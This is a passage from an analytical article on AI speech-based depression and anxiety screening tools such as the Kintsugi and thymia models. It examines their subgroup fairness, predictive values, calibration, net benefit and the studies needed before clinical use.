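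What differs is the position of the threshold. The calculation puts depressed men about 0.4 standard deviations below depressed women, and healthy men about 0.5 below healthy women. The same threshold is therefore too high for men if the aim is to catch the same share of cases. With a threshold that caught 74% of depressed men, specificity for men would be about 72%, still slightly above the women's 69%. (Like the published figures, these estimates leave out people with indeterminate results.)

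Different base rates can explain nearly all of the shift. A model that recognised a speaker's sex and adjusted its score for a prevalence of 37% instead of 48% would lower men's scores by about 0.4 standard deviations. The *Annals* tool may well have learned to do this, because the adjustment makes predictions more accurate overall.

If depression is less common among the men tested, a man is less likely to be depressed than a woman with the same vocal signs, so giving men lower scores can be accurate. But a single threshold on accurate probabilities will then usually catch a smaller share of depressed men than of depressed women. Separate thresholds would catch the same share of both, but a flagged man would be less likely to be depressed than a flagged woman. For screening, where a flag leads only to further questions, catching the same share of both seems more important.

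The tool also has low sensitivity and high specificity in people aged 60 or over. More training data on men and older people might improve it, but moving the threshold would do more to detect the depressed men it now misses.

### Subgroups in the thymia study

The British company thymia has reported similar results. *A multimodal Bayesian Network for symptom-level depression and anxiety prediction* (Norbury, Fairs and colleagues, 2025) tests a model that combines voice, speech timing and words. It reports AUROC within each group and the equalised-odds difference. This difference is usually the larger of two gaps between groups, one in sensitivity and the other in the share of healthy people flagged. Zero means that both rates are the same in the two groups.

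| Groups compared | Depression AUROC | Equalised-odds difference | Anxiety AUROC | Equalised-odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female / male at birth | 0.838 / 0.828 | 0.111 | 0.825 / 0.800 | 0.251 |
| Under 35 / 35 or over | 0.826 / 0.848 | 0.099 | 0.814 / 0.836 | 0.047 |
| White / other | 0.850 / 0.840 | 0.024 | 0.843 / 0.814 | 0.060 |
| UK accent / US or other | 0.835 / 0.846 | 0.085 | 0.821 / 0.831 | 0.167 |
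| No chronic illness / chronic illness | 0.839 / 0.840 | 0.038 | 0.835 / 0.814 | 0.050 |
| Laptop / phone or tablet | 0.831 / 0.856 | 0.054 | 0.839 / 0.819 | 0.106 |

The AUROCs differ by no more than 0.03 between groups, which could be due to chance in groups of this size, and they are close to the overall figures of 0.842 for depression and 0.831 for anxiety. This is reassuring, because the AUROCs within groups would be clearly lower if much of the model's performance came from recognising sex or age.

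The 0.251 gap for anxiety is serious, however. Norbury and colleagues attribute it to higher sensitivity in women, so the share of people with anxiety whom the model detected was about 25 percentage points higher among women than among men. The lower AUROC in men (0.800, compared with 0.825 in women) explains little of this gap, because under the equal-spread model it would reduce sensitivity by only about 5 points at the same specificity. The rest presumably comes from men getting lower scores in general. Norbury and colleagues suggest the higher rate of anxiety among women in their training data as a possible reason, and they propose calibrating the scores separately by sex.

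Readers could not have found the problem from the AUROC in either study. A company that reports only AUROC by group can truthfully describe its model as equally accurate for men and women, even if the product misses a much larger share of affected men than affected women.

### The same AUROC eleven times

Karlin and colleagues divided the Highmark members into 11 subgroups by age, sex, type of call and social vulnerability, a score for the member's neighbourhood based on 16 factors such as poverty and crowding. The tables give every subgroup the same AUROC as the overall figure, 0.83 in the development set and 0.81 in the blind set.

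These can't all be real subgroup results. The most vulnerable group in the blind set had only 51 members, so the standard error of its AUROC is about 0.06. One exact match with the overall figure would not be surprising, but 22 out of 22 would be very unlikely. Someone most likely copied the overall figures into each column. The supplement includes ROC curves for the blind subgroups, so Karlin and colleagues should be able to supply the correct numbers.

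Other measures in the same tables do vary. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 when predicted totals match actual totals perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated, ranges from 0.44 to 0.61. By social vulnerability, the results are:

| Social vulnerability | Concordance, development | Concordance, blind | Average error in points, development | Average error in points, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
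| 1 (least) | 0.61 | 0.61 | 3.76 | 3.83 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 3.90 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 3.98 | 4.18 |
| 4 (most) | 0.46 | 0.44 | 4.24 | 4.57 |

Karlin and colleagues describe the model as consistent across all major subgroups and note that most of the low values came from small groups. However, small group size makes results less certain without systematically lowering them, and the average error rises with vulnerability at every step in both sets. By a rough calculation, the gap in concordance between the least and most vulnerable groups is 1.8 standard errors in the development calls and 1.4 in the blind calls, or about 2.3 combined. Because this is the most striking of several comparisons, it warrants further study but doesn't prove bias. Concordance also depends on how widely depression scores vary within a group, so the correct AUROCs might differ less between groups.

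Highmark had no data on race or ethnicity, so the study can't show whether the model works equally well across those groups.

### Age, and groups too small to judge

Evidence on older people is mixed. The *Annals* tool separated cases from non-cases at least as well in people aged 60 or over as in younger people, and the Highmark model's concordance for members aged 65 or over (0.61) tied for its highest in the blind set. *Cross-Demographic Portability of Deep NLP-Based Depression Models* (2024) tested a text model on a general and a senior population. The model transferred well to seniors as a whole, but its performance fell as their age increased. In the general population, its performance in each age group closely tracked the amount of training data from that group.

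*Robust Speech and Natural Language Processing Models for Depression Screening* (2024) reports that AUROC did not differ significantly by gender, smoking or marital status, but was slightly lower for people aged 26 to 35. Performance also differed between locations, even though depression rates were similar. A single average over several sites can hide such differences.

Some fairness results are too imprecise to use. Riad divided the lowest F1-score in any subgroup by the overall F1-score, so a ratio of 1 would mean that no subgroup scored below the overall result. Averaged over ten questionnaire scales, the ratio was 0.86 for sex, 0.47 for education and 0.33 for age. For depression measured by the PHQ-9, it was 0 for both age and education, so the model correctly flagged no one in at least one age group and one education group.

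Only 19 of the 131 people in the test set had reached the PHQ-9 cut-off. Eight people had no diploma, and at the overall rate about one of them would have reached it. If the model missed that one person, the ratio would fall to 0. The method also compares the worst of four age groups with the average, but only the worse of two sexes, and the worst of four noisy results tends to be lower than the worse of two. Riad's figures therefore don't establish that the model is less fair by age than by sex.

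*A Fair and Transparent Framework for Speech-Based Depression Detection* (2026) reports results for a group of only six women aged 30 or under. For two versions of its model, this group's error measure is 0.67 with a standard deviation of 0.00. This standard deviation doesn't measure how much the result would change with six other women. The paper warns that small, unbalanced groups may produce apparent bias.

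### Accents, second languages and the released Kintsugi model

In thymia's comparison of accents, AUROC was about the same for people with a UK accent and for everyone else. For anxiety, however, the equalised-odds difference was 0.167, the second largest in the table. All the participants spoke English as a first language, and Norbury and colleagues say the model needs testing on more accents and on second-language speakers before clinical use.

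The other large English-language studies don't provide the missing results. Neither Kintsugi paper gives results by accent or first language, and Karlin and colleagues excluded calls in other languages, most of which involved an interpreter. Second-language speakers may pause to find a word, and a model could misclassify these pauses as the slow speech of depression. Transcription errors could add to the problem for models that use words. These studies don't show how large the effect is.

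The Kintsugi model released in 2026 has been tested blind only on speakers from the same source as its training data. Abramenko and colleagues drew the training and test speakers from the same recruitment, and all of them chose from the same kind of prompts. The test set of 5,353 people, about 2,200 of them men, is large enough for precise subgroup results, but the paper lists the demographics without reporting performance for any group. No independent test of the model appears to have been published.

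Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because the model is public. A clinic would need a recording of at least 30 seconds and a PHQ-9 total for each patient, and it should note sex, age and first language. It should apply the released thresholds unchanged before trying others. Otherwise it could miss the kind of failure seen in PDCH, where a model classified every patient as negative.

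## What a positive result means for a patient

The probability that a patient with a positive result has depression depends on the prevalence of depression among the people tested, as well as on the classifier's sensitivity and specificity.

### The same test at three prevalences

Mazur and colleagues reported a sensitivity of 71.3% and a specificity of 73.5% for the earlier Kintsugi tool, and put the prevalence of major depressive episodes in the United States at 8.6%. At that prevalence, 86 of every 1,000 people who get a positive or negative result would have depression. The tool would flag 61 of them and miss 25. It would also flag 242 of the 914 people without depression, so only 61 of the 303 people flagged, or 20%, would have the condition.

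| Of 1,000 people with a result | Prevalence 8.6% | Prevalence 30% | Prevalence 45.6% (the study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases flagged | 61 | 214 | 325 |
| Cases missed | 25 | 86 | 131 |
| False alarms | 242 | 186 | 144 |
| Correctly cleared | 672 | 514 | 400 |
| Positive predictive value | 20% | 54% | 69% |
| Negative predictive value | 96% | 86% | 75% |

The last column reproduces the paper's predictive values, 69.3% and 75.3%. They are correct for a group of volunteers in which nearly half reached the PHQ-9 cut-off. Mazur and colleagues acknowledge that high prevalence raises the positive predictive value, but they don't recalculate it for the general population.

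Bayes' rule does the same calculation in one line:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

The right prevalence for a clinic depends on what counts as a case. Mazur and colleagues tested the tool against PHQ-9 totals, but the 8.6% refers to a disorder, and high PHQ-9 scores can be much more common than the disorder itself. In the 44 studies pooled in *Accuracy of the PHQ-2 Alone and in Combination with the PHQ-9* (Levis, Sun and colleagues, 2020), 25% of participants scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9. In the paper's full collection of 100 datasets, only 10% had major depression. In a clinic with similar patients, someone the tool flags has about a 47% chance of scoring 10 or more on the questionnaire, but only about a 23% chance of having major depression, if the tool detects the diagnosis as accurately as it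 predicts the questionnaire result.

These calculations also assume that specificity stays the same in a healthier population. It might improve, because fewer people without depression would have totals just below the cut-off, where the tool makes many of its false alarms. But even with a specificity of 80%, the positive predictive value at 8.6% prevalence would rise to only 25%.

### Likelihood ratios

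Likelihood ratios separate the effect of the test result from the effect of prevalence. The positive likelihood ratio is the share of cases flagged divided by the share of non-cases flagged, here 71.3% / 26.5%, or 2.7. The negative likelihood ratio is the share of cases cleared divided by the share of non-cases cleared, here 28.7% / 73.5%, or 0.39.

A likelihood ratio multiplies odds, which are the number of cases per non-case. At 8.6% prevalence, the odds are 86 to 914, or 0.094. A positive result raises them to 0.253, which is a probability of 0.253 / 1.253, or 20%.

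| Test | Positive ratio | Negative ratio | Chance after a positive result | Chance after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kintsugi, *Annals* study | 2.7 | 0.39 | 20% | 3.5% |
| Kintsugi, 2026 model | 2.5 | 0.41 | 19% | 3.7% |
| thymia, depression | 4.7 | 0.46 | 31% | 4.1% |
| PHQ-9, cut-off 10 | 5.7 | 0.18 | 35% | 1.6% |

The last two columns are calculated for a prevalence of 8.6%. The second row is approximate because it uses the matched figure of 71.1% from Abramenko and colleagues, which is an average over two cut-offs. The PHQ-9 row uses the results of Negeri and colleagues, who compared the PHQ-9 with clinical interviews. Clinical interviews are a harder standard than the questionnaire labels used for the speech results, but the PHQ-9 is still clearly better at ruling depression out.

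Norbury and colleagues, who published the thymia likelihood ratios, misread one of them in their text. They write that a ratio of about 5 makes a person five times more likely to have the condition. This cannot be right, because about 31% of the people in their test had depression, and five times 31% is more than 100%. A positive result raises the odds of depression nearly fivefold, which takes the probability from 31% to 69%, a little over double.

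The two ratios also determine the sensitivity and specificity, which the paper doesn't report for its overall results. Sensitivity must equal 4.7 × (1 − specificity), and the share of cases missed must equal 0.46 × specificity. Together, these equations give a sensitivity of about 60% and a specificity of about 87%. For anxiety, the ratios of 5.4 and 0.55 imply a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 91%, so at this threshold the model misses half the people with anxiety.

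### How thymia built its model

The thymia study appeared as a preprint in December 2025 and in *Scientific Reports* in February 2026. It used recordings from 30,135 adults in the United Kingdom and United States. The company recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, with quotas to include enough people with a mental health diagnosis. It asked them to read Aesop's fable "The North Wind and the Sun" aloud and describe their mood over the past two weeks, for about a minute each. They also filled in the PHQ-8 and GAD-7.

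The researchers first trained small neural networks to predict each of 15 symptoms, such as poor sleep or uncontrollable worry. Separate networks used the reading, the sound of the mood answer, and the words of that answer. A Bayesian network, a map of how some probabilities depend on others, then combined these predictions into a probability of depression and one of anxiety. For example, low energy makes loss of interest more likely in this map. If a patient is sleeping badly because she is caring for a sick relative, a clinician can disconnect the sleep symptom and recalculate her probability of depression.

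Norbury and colleagues developed their model on data from 21,379 people, adjusted its final probabilities using another 6,325, and tested it on 2,431 people whose data they collected after fixing the model's structure. AUROC was 0.842 for depression and 0.831 for anxiety. The design is careful, though the test participants came from the same website and did the same tasks as the other participants.

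The mood question overlaps heavily with the questionnaires, which also ask about the past two weeks. Norbury and colleagues acknowledge this. In the preprint's supplement, they report how well the model ranked people in the development data when it received only some of the inputs:

| Input | AUROC, depression | AUROC, anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Reading aloud | 0.717 | 0.705 |
| Sound of the mood answer | 0.772 | 0.776 |
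| Words of the mood answer | 0.783 | 0.805 |
| Both sound inputs | 0.783 | 0.783 |
| Everything | 0.837 | 0.836 |

The reading task is the best test of the voice alone, because everyone says the same words. The score of 0.717 on this task is close to the 0.69 and 0.67 that the Kintsugi model reached on cloned voices reading from novels. To reach 0.84, a clinic has to ask patients about their mood, so it can't expect the same score from software that listens to an ordinary appointment.

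### Why the results cover 1,489 people

The depression results cover only 1,489 of the 2,431 people in the test set, and the anxiety results cover 1,477. Norbury and colleagues counted someone as a case if they scored 10 or more and reported a previous mental health diagnosis of any kind. Non-cases had to score below 10 and report no diagnosis. The researchers excluded anyone whose score and history disagreed.

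According to the published counts, the test set had 1,057 people with a diagnosis, 1,307 without, and 67 whose answer was missing or withheld. If 31% of the 1,489 people the study kept were cases, it left out about 595 people with a diagnosis and a low depression score, and about 280 with a high score and no diagnosis. The 280 matter most because screening is meant to find people who have symptoms but no diagnosis. The 595 presumably include many people who have recovered or are responding to treatment, and the model might still classify some of them as depressed.

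The definition still includes some people near the cut-off. For example, a person with a total of 9 and no diagnosis counts as a non-case. Norbury and colleagues checked that both groups covered a wide range of totals. They chose the definition because earlier acoustic models trained on it had performed better, even when tested on a simple cut-off. That is a good reason to train on it, but not to leave the people it excludes out of the main test.

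The evidence is mixed on how much the exclusions raised the AUROC. Norbury and colleagues also tested definitions that ignore diagnosis. AUROC was 0.852 for people with at least five frequent depressive symptoms, including low mood or loss of interest, and 0.829 for a looser rule requiring four symptoms. But people with several frequent symptoms are easier to detect than people who reach a PHQ-8 total of 10 through many mild ones. The model's predicted severity correlated at 0.55 with PHQ-8 totals. Under the normal model used earlier for borderline cases, that correlation implies an AUROC of about 0.76 if the highest-scoring 30% are cases. An AUROC for the ordinary cut-off of 10 in all 2,431 people would show which estimate is closer.

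### Calibration

An accurate probability is more useful to a patient than a flag. Researchers check accuracy with a calibration curve. They group people by predicted probability and plot each group's average prediction against the share who turned out to have the condition. A well-calibrated model's points lie along the diagonal.

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between predicted and observed shares, weighted by the number of people in each group. Here is an invented example with 1,000 people:

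| Predicted probability | People | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 12% | 0.02 |
| 40% | 300 | 35% | 0.05 |
| 80% | 100 | 70% | 0.10 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points. This is an average, and the gap for the people at highest risk is 10 percentage points, so the calibration curve is worth seeing too.

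To calibrate the thymia model, Norbury and colleagues fitted curves that convert its raw output into observed frequencies. The curves can create ties between two people's scores but never reverse their order. On the test set, the expected calibration error (ECE), calculated using ten groups, was 0.018 for depression and 0.015 for anxiety. These results are excellent because, by a rough calculation, even a perfectly calibrated model would typically show an ECE of about 0.02 by chance in a sample this small.

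A model can have a low ECE without being able to distinguish people with depression from those without it. A program that gave everyone a 31% chance of depression would have an ECE of 0 in a group with 31% prevalence. The Brier score reflects both calibration and the ability to distinguish the two groups. It is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a case and 0 for a non-case. If the model gives someone an 80% chance, the squared difference is 0.04 if she has depression and 0.64 if she doesn't. The program that gave everyone 31% would have a Brier score of 0.21, and a perfect one would score 0. Norbury and colleagues report only how Brier scores differ between demographic groups, so readers can't compare the model's overall score with these values.

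### When the prevalence changes

A model calibrated where depression is common will overstate the risk where it is rare. If cases and non-cases otherwise sound the same in both places, the correction is simple:

New odds = old odds × (odds at the new prevalence / odds at the old prevalence)

Going from 31% to 8.6% means multiplying the odds by about 0.21.

| Model's probability, calibrated at 31% prevalence | Corrected probability at 8.6% prevalence |
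|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 17% |
| 70% | 33% |
| 90% | 65% |

Without the correction, a clinician might tell a patient that her chance of having depression is about one in two when it is really about one in six. The clinician could not detect this error from the AUROC.

Norbury and colleagues argue that a prevalence of about 30% is reasonable for British primary care, citing an estimate that four in ten consultations involve mental health. But many of those consultations will be with patients whose depression the doctor already knows about, so the prevalence of undetected depression among everyone else must be lower. The study also excluded people whose score and diagnosis disagreed, so the model's probabilities are calibrated only for the people who remained. A clinic can't tell in advance which of its patients would have been excluded, so it should check calibration on all of them.

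### Net benefit

Even with accurate probabilities, a clinic has to decide how many unnecessary assessments it would accept to find one more case before it can choose whom to assess. If it would accept nine, it should assess anyone with at least a 10% chance of depression, because assessing ten people at 10% finds one case on average. This 10% is called the threshold probability.

Net benefit uses this trade-off to put cases found and false alarms on one scale:

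Net benefit = (cases found − false alarms × p / (1 − p)) / people tested

Here p is the threshold probability. At a threshold of 10%, each false alarm offsets a ninth of a detected case. At 8.6% prevalence, the *Annals* tool detects 61 cases and raises 242 false alarms per 1,000 people, which gives a net of 61 − 242 / 9, or 34 cases. Assessing everyone would give 86 − 914 / 9, or −16, and assessing nobody would give 0, so using the tool is the best of the three options at this threshold.

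| Threshold probability | False alarms accepted per case | Use the tool | Assess everyone | Assess nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49 | 56 | 67 | 0 |
| 5% | 19 | 49 | 38 | 0 |
| 10% | 9 | 34 | −16 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 1 | −143 | 0 |
| 30% | 2.3 | −42 | −306 | 0 |

All values are calculated and given as net cases found per 1,000 people. A decision curve plots these values over a range of threshold probabilities. The tool is the best option when the threshold is between 3.5%, the chance that a person it clears has depression, and 20%, the chance that a person it flags does. Below that range, a clinic should assess even the people the tool clears, and above it, the tool's flags aren't reliable enough to act on.

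With a calibrated model, the clinic can set the model's threshold to its own threshold probability. Norbury and colleagues recommend decision curves for this purpose but don't publish one. Their example threshold of 0.5 gives a missed case and a false alarm equal weight, yet they defend the model's false positives because missing a case is usually worse. A lower threshold would fit that argument better. Under the equal-spread model, it could catch 80% of cases at about 72% specificity.

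### Questionnaire, speech test or both

A speech test also has to compete with questionnaires. The shortest, the PHQ-2, consists of the first two PHQ-9 questions, on low mood and loss of interest, and is scored from 0 to 6. The next table uses the *Annals* figures for speech and, for questionnaires, the accuracy that Levis and colleagues found against semi-structured interviews. It again assumes 1,000 people, of whom 86 have depression.

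| Strategy | Missed cases | False alarms | Full PHQ-9s needed | Net benefit at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-2 for everyone, cut-off 2 | 8 | 302 | 0 | 45 |
| PHQ-2 for everyone, cut-off 3 | 24 | 137 | 0 | 47 |
| PHQ-9 for everyone | 12 | 137 | 1,000 | 59 |
| PHQ-2 (cut-off 2), then PHQ-9 | 15 | 119 | 380 | 57 |
| Speech test for everyone | 25 | 242 | 0 | 34 |
| Speech test, then PHQ-9 | 33 | 36 | 303 | 49 |

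With a cut-off of 3, the two-question PHQ-2 finds as many cases as the speech test, with little more than half the false alarms. The comparison isn't quite fair, because only the speech test was measured against the PHQ-9. *An examination of the psychometric properties of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9)* offers a closer match, comparing the PHQ-2 with PHQ-9 results in a multiracial American population. At the same cut-off, the PHQ-2 had 73% sensitivity and 96% specificity for at least moderate depression. But this comparison favours the PHQ-2, since its two questions are part of the PHQ-9. The real gap is probably between those in the two comparisons, and the PHQ-2 does better in both.

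Giving a PHQ-9 after a positive speech result removes most of the false alarms. It can't catch the 25 cases that the speech test missed, and it misses a few more. Someone who tests positive on both has a 59% chance of having depression.

The 59% chance assumes that the speech test and the PHQ-9 make unrelated mistakes. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, the two steps together miss only 25 cases but produce 137 false alarms, and the chance falls to 31%. Some overlap is likely, because the developers trained the speech model on PHQ-9 totals.

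### The case for a weaker test that reaches more people

Developers reply that the PHQ-9's accuracy does little for patients who are never given the questionnaire. This is Chang's main argument to the FDA, and she urges regulators not to let "the pursuit of perfection delay the delivery of progress".

The arithmetic partly supports Chang. Suppose a health system has 10,000 patients, 860 of them with depression, and gives the PHQ-9 to 4% of them all, about the screening rate Chang cites. It finds about 30 cases, with 55 false alarms. If it instead runs the *Annals* tool on everyone, and 35% get no result, as Chang allows, it finds about 400 cases, with about 1,570 false alarms. It would have to give the PHQ-9 to 54% of its patients to find as many cases.

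Those 400 people benefit only if someone follows up nearly 2,000 flags. Suppose the system can offer 400 diagnostic interviews:

| How the system fills 400 interviews | Full PHQ-9s needed | Cases found |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among people the speech test flags | 0 | 81 |
| PHQ-9 alone | 1,900 | 140 |
| Speech test, then PHQ-9, with unrelated errors | 1,360 | 237 |
| Speech test, then PHQ-9, with maximum overlap of errors | 610 | 124 |

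Speech analysis works best here for choosing who should fill in the questionnaire. If its errors are unrelated to the questionnaire's, this approach finds more cases than the PHQ-9 alone and takes fewer forms. But the system would still have to collect hundreds more forms than the 400 it manages now, perhaps three times as many. The developers' argument therefore assumes that clinics too busy to hand out questionnaires will make time for them once software has flagged someone. This is plausible, since a flag gives staff a reason to ask, but Chang's slides don't demonstrate it. Their one case study, of the behavioural health company Dreavita, includes a claimed 19-fold return on investment but not the number of patients found or treated. Kintsugi has closed, so it can no longer collect that evidence. In *Kintsugi's Next Chapter*, Chang blames the closure on bad timing and a "distressed market".

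How many people a speech-based tool can reach also depends on whether patients agree to be recorded. In a survey by Norbury and colleagues of 230 British people with a mental health diagnosis, 71% were at least somewhat interested in such a tool and 10% were concerned. Everyone surveyed had signed up to a research website, so ordinary patients may be less willing.

If the software ran at every appointment, more patients would get a false alarm over time. One test wrongly flags 27% of people without depression. Over three visits, about 60% of them would get at least one false alarm if the errors were independent. The real figure would be lower, because the model would probably flag many of the same people each time.

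Mazur and colleagues consider the risk from missed cases minimal because the tool is meant to supplement existing screening. That holds only if staff disregard negative results. If they skip a PHQ-9 they would otherwise have given because of a negative result, they will miss people they would have found.

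## The evidence needed before clinical use

The large speech studies compared scores with questionnaires, mostly among volunteers, so they can't show what would happen if a clinic used the software with its own patients. Finding out takes several kinds of study, and their order matters because a trial isn't worth paying for if the test's scores change from day to day.

Reporting guidelines cover most of the steps. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a 27-item checklist for papers on prediction models. STARD-AI (2025) is for studies of diagnostic accuracy and adds or changes 18 items in the STARD 2015 checklist. DECIDE-AI (2022) is for the first small studies in live clinical care, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomised trials. GRRAS (2011), for studies of repeatability, predates this kind of software. All of them list what a paper should report, so a badly designed study can comply in full. PROBAST+AI (2025),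 an appraisal tool for prediction models, helps readers judge whether a study's design has biased its result.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | Guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed model and threshold | That all later results describe the same test | Whether the test is any good | TRIPOD+AI |
| Clinician interviews with consecutive patients | Sensitivity and specificity in the intended setting | Whether staff use the results well | STARD-AI, PROBAST+AI |
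| Two recordings of each person | How much of the score is noise | Whether the rest reflects depression | GRRAS |
| Clinicians using the test | Misread results, ignored flags, lost time | Whether patients recover | DECIDE-AI |
| A randomised trial | Whether patients do better | Whether the benefit survives later changes | CONSORT-AI |
| Monitoring after release | Faults and gradual changes | Missed cases, unless staff also check people the test cleared | The regulator's conditions |

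### Fixing the test

A speech test includes the question people answer, the minimum length of speech, the transcription software, the neural network, the thresholds and the rule for unusable recordings. All of these affect who gets flagged, so researchers should freeze them before the validation study and give the whole package a version number. STARD-AI, like the 2015 STARD checklist, requires researchers to report which thresholds they set in advance and which they found by exploring the data.

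Users of the released Kintsugi model can tune their own thresholds on the scores that Kintsugi published. This is useful, but two clinics that set different thresholds are using different tests, so neither can rely on the other's accuracy figures.

Developers dislike freezing a model that they could keep improving. Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, describes this as a poor fit between AI and rules written with hip implants and pacemakers in mind. FDA staff outlined a partial solution at an advisory committee meeting in November 2025. According to the agency's summary, *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a company can file a "predetermined change control plan" for future updates. The company sets out in advance what it will change and how it will check the result, so that it can improve the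 model without leaving the new version untested.

### Interviews with consecutive patients

For the validation study, researchers should invite every eligible patient who attends the clinic over a set period. This brings in people whom online recruitment tends to miss, such as those with a recent bereavement, a bad cold or no interest in research. A clinician who hasn't seen the speech result should then interview each patient, ideally with the SCID-5. Researchers should test the model on a recording made the way the clinic would make it, not on the diagnostic interview.

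The number of people needed depends mainly on sensitivity, because cases are scarce. Suppose the true sensitivity is 80% and the researchers want the lower end of the 95% interval to be at 75%, a margin of 5 percentage points. The usual formula is:

Cases needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / margin²

Estimating a sensitivity of 80% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires 246 people who have the condition (3.84 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.0025). At a prevalence of 8.6%, researchers must recruit about 2,900 people to find that many. If 35% of people get an indeterminate result and are excluded from the calculation, researchers must recruit about 4,400.

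Even that number is too small for a study that must show a lower bound of at least 75%. If the true sensitivity is 80%, about half of such studies will observe a lower value by chance and miss the threshold. An 80% chance of success requires replacing the 1.96 in the formula with 2.80.

| Aim | Cases | People at 8.6% prevalence | People if 35% are indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound at 75% on average | 246 | 2,900 | 4,400 |
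| 80% chance that the lower bound reaches 75% | 503 | 5,850 | 9,000 |

A sample of 2,900 people would include more than 2,600 without depression, which is enough to estimate specificity. But its 246 cases of depression are only enough to establish the bound on sensitivity for the group as a whole. The gaps in the *Annals* and thymia studies make it desirable to establish the same bound separately for men and women, which would require 246 men and 246 women with depression.

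Interviews require the most resources. Chang told the November meeting that each SCID-5 took an hour and a half to two hours, according to the FDA's full transcript. Interviewing 4,400 people would therefore take clinicians 6,600 to 8,800 hours. Researchers could save time by skipping people with indeterminate results, but then nobody would know how many of them were depressed.

Researchers commonly save money in one of two ways. They can interview everyone the test flags but only a random quarter of those it clears. They then count each missed case they find as four, which makes the sensitivity estimate much less precise. Or they can recruit people who already report symptoms. This requires far fewer participants because more of them are cases, but it measures how the test performs on patients a doctor might have asked about their mental health anyway.

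### Recording the same person twice

A repeatability study records people twice within a period too short for their depression to have changed, say two or three days, and compares the scores. It should vary the conditions that vary in practice, including the phone, the room, the time of day and the topic. The paired clips that Abramenko and colleagues used in training can't replace such a study, because each pair came from a single sitting, so the speaker's mood and usually the microphone were the same.

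Even when a test's scores look highly repeatable, many people can get a different result the second time they take it. The next table is calculated for normally distributed scores and a threshold that flags half the people tested.

| Correlation between the two scores | People whose result changes |
|---|---|
| 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.90 | 14% |
| 0.95 | 10% |

Monitoring a patient over time requires better repeatability than screening does. If repeat scores correlate at 0.90, a person's score has to move by almost 0.9 standard deviations before chance is an unlikely explanation. Under the equal-spread model, the released Kintsugi model's average scores for people with and without depression are only 1.13 standard deviations apart. A clinician could therefore rarely tell a real improvement from noise unless the patient had recovered almost completely.

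High repeatability does not prove that a score is accurate, because a program that recognised only the speaker's sex would give each person the same score every time. Researchers should therefore also record people before and after treatment. A useful monitoring score would stay steady in people whose symptoms are stable and fall in those who recover.

### Clinicians as users

FDA staff told the committee that a mental health diagnostic carries two kinds of risk: the output may be wrong, or someone may misinterpret or misuse it. Accuracy studies cover only the first. To study the second, researchers have to watch clinicians use the test and see, for example, whether they mistake an indeterminate result for a mild one or stop giving the PHQ-9 to people the software has cleared. DECIDE-AI calls for studies to report how often users departed from the system's advice and why, along with any errors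 and harms.

At the same meeting, Chang described the closest thing to such evidence for the Kintsugi tool. The behavioural health company Dreavita had used it in a few hundred visits. In one of them, it flagged depression in a veteran who had come in about post-traumatic stress. Chang said the depression would otherwise have taken five or six visits to detect, and that the number of patients dropping out had roughly halved. But she gave no comparison group, and a tool that flags many people will flag some of them correctly by chance. Depression is also common among people with post-traumatic stress, so a clinician should ask the veteran about it anyway.

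Dreavita's owner also used the scores to compare how quickly different therapists' patients improved. This is a different use from screening, and FDA staff said testing has to match the specific use, such as helping with a first diagnosis or tracking symptoms in someone already diagnosed. One therapist's patients could appear to improve more slowly only because more of them were men, older or recorded on poor microphones.

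FDA staff said they consider whether people know how a device works and which of their information it analyses, and gave vocal analysis as an example. Chang told the same meeting that her company's software was "invisible to the patient". Clinics would need to tell patients about the software, and some patients would then decline or speak more guardedly. A validation study whose participants know they are being recorded but not why could therefore give results that don't hold in practice.

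### Whether care improves

Accurate screening helps only if it leads to treatment that patients would not otherwise have had. The evidence for depression questionnaires is fairly good. The review behind the USPSTF's recommendation to screen all adults pooled eight randomised trials with 10,244 participants, and the odds of depression 6 to 12 months later were 40% lower in the screened groups. However, many of the programmes included other support, such as staff training or help with arranging treatment, so the trials don't show how much of the benefit came from the questionnaire. The UK National Screening Committee does not recommend screening adults for depression.

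The two direct trials of anxiety screening found no benefit, so the USPSTF based its recommendation on two other findings combined, that questionnaires can identify people with anxiety disorders and that treatment helps people who have them. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against screening older adults for anxiety or any adults for suicide risk.

A speech test could rely on the same linked argument only if it finds the same kind of patient. People who score high on a questionnaire have reported feeling bad, as have most people in treatment trials. Someone whom the software flags but who denies any symptoms may not accept treatment or benefit from it. Finding such people is one of the main attractions of a speech test, but existing trials provide the least evidence about them.

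A direct trial would be large. Suppose that 86 of every 1,000 patients have depression and their doctors have already identified half of them, leaving 43 undetected. The *Annals* tool would flag about 31 of the 43. If staff followed up all 31, and treatment raised the chance of recovery by 20 percentage points, about six more people per 1,000 would recover. A trial that compared depression rates among all patients, say 6.0% without the tool and 5.4% with it, would need about 23,000 people in each group.

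Assessing everyone at the start makes the trial much smaller, because the researchers can then compare only the people whose depression was unrecognised. Using invented recovery rates of 40% without the tool and 54% with it, the trial would need about 200 such people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could find them by assessing about 9,000 patients. A trial that randomised whole clinics would need more people. But assessing everyone also means the researchers would know about untreated depression in the comparison group. They would have to tell the doctors about anyone at risk of suicide, which would help some people in that group and shrink the difference between the groups.

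### After release

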